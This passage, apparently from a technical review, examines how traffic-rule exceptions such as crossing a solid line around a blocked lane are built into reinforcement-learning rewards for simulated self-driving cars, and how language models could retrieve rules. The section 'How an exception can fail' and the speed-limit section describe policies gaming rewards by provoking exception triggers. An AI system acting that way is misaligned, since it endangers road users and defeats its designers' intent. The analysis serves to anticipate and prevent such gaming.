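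Bogdoll and colleagues start from the German ban on crossing a solid line and cite a driving-licence website as the source for an exception when the lane is blocked. They provide 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80 m route and one object or vehicle in the way. Qin used 800 of these scenarios for training and 200 for evaluation.

The policy receives an overhead image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses among seven actions. While the car is in its lane, each action sets a different sideways position for the end of the next trajectory, in steps of half a lane width. Once outside it, the car can only hold its position or return to the centre. Software turns the choice into a smooth trajectory, and a conventional controller follows it at a steady 20 to 30 km/h.

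The policy therefore cannot stop. The experiments test whether a car can steer around an obstacle and come back, but not whether it can decide between waiting and crossing. Neither Qin nor Bogdoll and colleagues describe any oncoming traffic, which usually makes that decision difficult.

The reward adds a bonus for finishing, a speed term and three rule penalties. In Qin's version, the rule penalties are

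$$r_{\text{rules}} = -c\,[\text{collision}] \;-\; \rho\, l\, d\,[\text{out of lane}] \;-\; \rho\, l\,[\text{off the road}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the breach occurs and 0 otherwise, l is the distance covered in the step, d is the sideways offset and c is a scaling factor. The factor ρ is normally 1 and drops to 0.1 when the current trajectory starts or ends within 10 m of the obstacle. Finishing in the right lane earns 60 points, and finishing outside it earns 10.

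Suppose the car drives 20 m at an offset of 3.5 m, one full lane. The full lane penalty is 70 points, which more than cancels the bonus. The exception reduces the penalty to 7 points. This reward is a weighted sum with a context-dependent weight. Bogdoll and colleagues call it a rulebook, but it lacks the strict ranking that Censi and colleagues defined.

The exception is also broader than the legal one because it cuts the penalty for leaving the road to a tenth of its normal value as well, although the traffic rule concerns only the line.

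#### Results

The study compared six versions in three pairs, each with one version that included the exception and one that did not. One pair used Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and chose acceleration and steering directly. The other two pairs used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how a scene will develop and trains its policy on imagined drives. One DreamerV3 pair also chose acceleration and steering directly, while the other chose trajectories.

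The versions that controlled acceleration and steering scored close to zero for finishing, and the exception made no clear difference to them. DreamerV3 with trajectories did far better, and the exception raised its scores further. So most of the improvement came from letting the policy choose among trajectories.

Bogdoll and colleagues report these results as training curves, without a final success rate. Qin writes that "more than seventy percent" of evaluation drives succeeded after sufficient training, but the sentence is ambiguous and refers to a curve of average scores. A drive scores 1 if the car finishes in its lane and 0.5 if it reaches the end outside it. An average of 0.7 could mean that 70% of drives succeeded fully and the rest failed, or that only 40% succeeded fully and the rest ended in the wrong lane. Each evaluation had only 20 drives, so even 14 full successes would be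 compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%.

Neither text reports total rule violations. Qin plots violations for individual drives, and the driving looks sensible in some of them. One car passed an obstacle near the roadside without breaking any rule, and another moved over only as far as necessary. Without totals, it is unclear whether the exception led to unnecessary crossings. A useful test would include drives with a free lane, a slow vehicle or a queue, and count how often the car crossed the line.

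Qin describes three kinds of failure. Some cars left the road and hit something beside it, some returned to their lane before passing the obstacle, and some changed lane too late. Bogdoll and colleagues found that early returns caused most failures. Qin suggests that better estimates of the obstacle's position and size would help. The reward may contribute too, since even the reduced lane penalty encourages a quick return, and the reduced penalty for leaving the road does less to deter cars from avoiding the obstacle that way.

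Qin chose the 10 m range by intuition and tuned the penalty factors by repeated trials. The software got the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. Qin warns that the method may not work at higher speeds.

### Looking up exceptions with a language model

Someone has to write each of these exceptions by hand, and traffic law contains many. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes how language models could help, either by translating rules into formal logic in advance or by finding and interpreting the relevant rules during a drive.

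*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, describes the scene from the car's cameras. A search program retrieves the five most relevant sentences from a collection of Massachusetts statutes, the state driver's manual, Boston traffic rules, court cases and driving norms. GPT-4o uses them to judge whether each possible action is lawful and whether it is safe, and the system keeps only actions that are both.

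The tests included 30 written scenarios, some of which turn on an exception:

| Scenario | With the retrieved rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left on red from one one-way street into another | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Pass a stopped school bus on a divided road | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Drive straight through a T-junction without signs, at constant speed | Unlawful | Lawful |

In the first two cases, the model applied the general ban but missed the exception until it was given the text. The third case is less convincing because the retrieved sentence is advice from the driver's manual that drivers who may have the right of way should make sure others are yielding. Cai and colleagues intend their system to separate such advice from legal duties, but here it seems to have treated the advice as a duty.

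Statutes often put an exception in a different section from the rule, so a search that returns five sentences may retrieve the ban but miss the exception, which would make the car too cautious. The opposite error, in which the model finds an exception but misses one of its conditions, is more dangerous.

Cai and colleagues do not use these judgements to train a driving policy. A designer could use them to trigger a reward machine, but training takes millions of steps, and calling a large language model at each one would be slow. Looking up the rules once per scenario, or only when the scene changes, would be more practical.

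### How an exception can fail

A policy may learn to create the conditions that trigger an exception. Suppose the machine counts a lane as blocked once the car has stood behind a stationary vehicle for ten seconds. The car could wait ten seconds in a queue at a red light, then overtake the queue in the oncoming lane without a penalty. This resembles the behavior of the Roach policies that stopped at green lights to wait for the next red.

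The policy in the Karlsruhe experiments cannot create an obstacle, but it may receive the exception's lower penalty early. A trajectory that aims for 10 m/s after four seconds is roughly 30 to 40 m long, and it qualifies even if only its end lies near the obstacle. The lower penalty can therefore begin 40 m or more before the obstacle, on a route of 80 m.

Designers can make a policy less likely to learn to trigger exceptions by choosing triggers that the car does not control. They can also ensure that the car never earns more reward in the exceptional state than it would have on a clear road. To check whether a policy has learned to cause the trigger, they could train one policy with the exception and one without, then compare how often the trigger occurs on the same roads. Neither Qin nor Bogdoll and colleagues report such a comparison.

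The software may also misread the situation. Yan and colleagues, like the Karlsruhe group, take the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so their results don't cover such errors. On real roads, queues are much more common than broken-down lorries. Suppose a car meets 50 queues for every real obstruction, recognises 95% of the obstructions and mistakes 1% of the queues for obstructions. It will be overtaking a queue about a third of the times it applies the exception.

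Wrongly applying an exception is a more serious error than missing one, because driving into the oncoming lane is more dangerous than waiting behind a lorry. This favours strict conditions for applying an exception, with a remote supervisor to help when the car is unsure.

Other exceptions will be missing altogether. Qin mentions making way for an ambulance, following temporary rules at roadworks and swerving to avoid a pedestrian, but codes only the exception for a blocked lane. Each added exception needs its own trigger and tests. If ten exceptions can apply in any combination, a single machine may need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states to keep track of them. Abouelazm and colleagues acknowledge this risk of over-engineering. Separate machines for each exception would need fewer states, but the designer would have to decide what happens when the machines conflict.

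If a situation isn't on the list of exceptions, the normal rule stays in force and the car may get stuck. A car that ranks its rules by priority can still find a way out, provided that the rules cover whatever is at stake, but that way out may be illegal.

### Exceptions to the speed limit

The Karlsruhe reward does not relax the speed limit. It deducts points for speeds outside 10 to 50 km/h and does not reduce this penalty beside an obstacle. The penalty has little influence on the versions that choose trajectories, because their speed is fixed within that range. The machine by Yan and colleagues has no exception for speed, and the examples from Cai and colleagues concern red lights, school buses and right of way.

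The action mask by Hu and colleagues contains an exception for cars about to merge. The exception depends on where the car is on the road, which the software can hardly misread in a simulator, but it applies whether or not the car needs the extra speed.

One reason for the scarcity may be that the law gives ordinary cars so few exceptions of this kind. The main one is for emergencies in which speeding prevents something worse, and a policy can help create those emergencies through its own driving. The narrow exception suggested earlier allows an extra 10 km/h for three seconds, which gains 8.3 m per use. A policy that provoked the exception every 100 m, by merging late or cutting in, would gain about 8% in distance.

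The designer can remove that incentive by capping the progress reward at the speed limit, as *Beyond Policy Support* does. The car can still accelerate out of danger, but it gets no progress reward for the extra distance.
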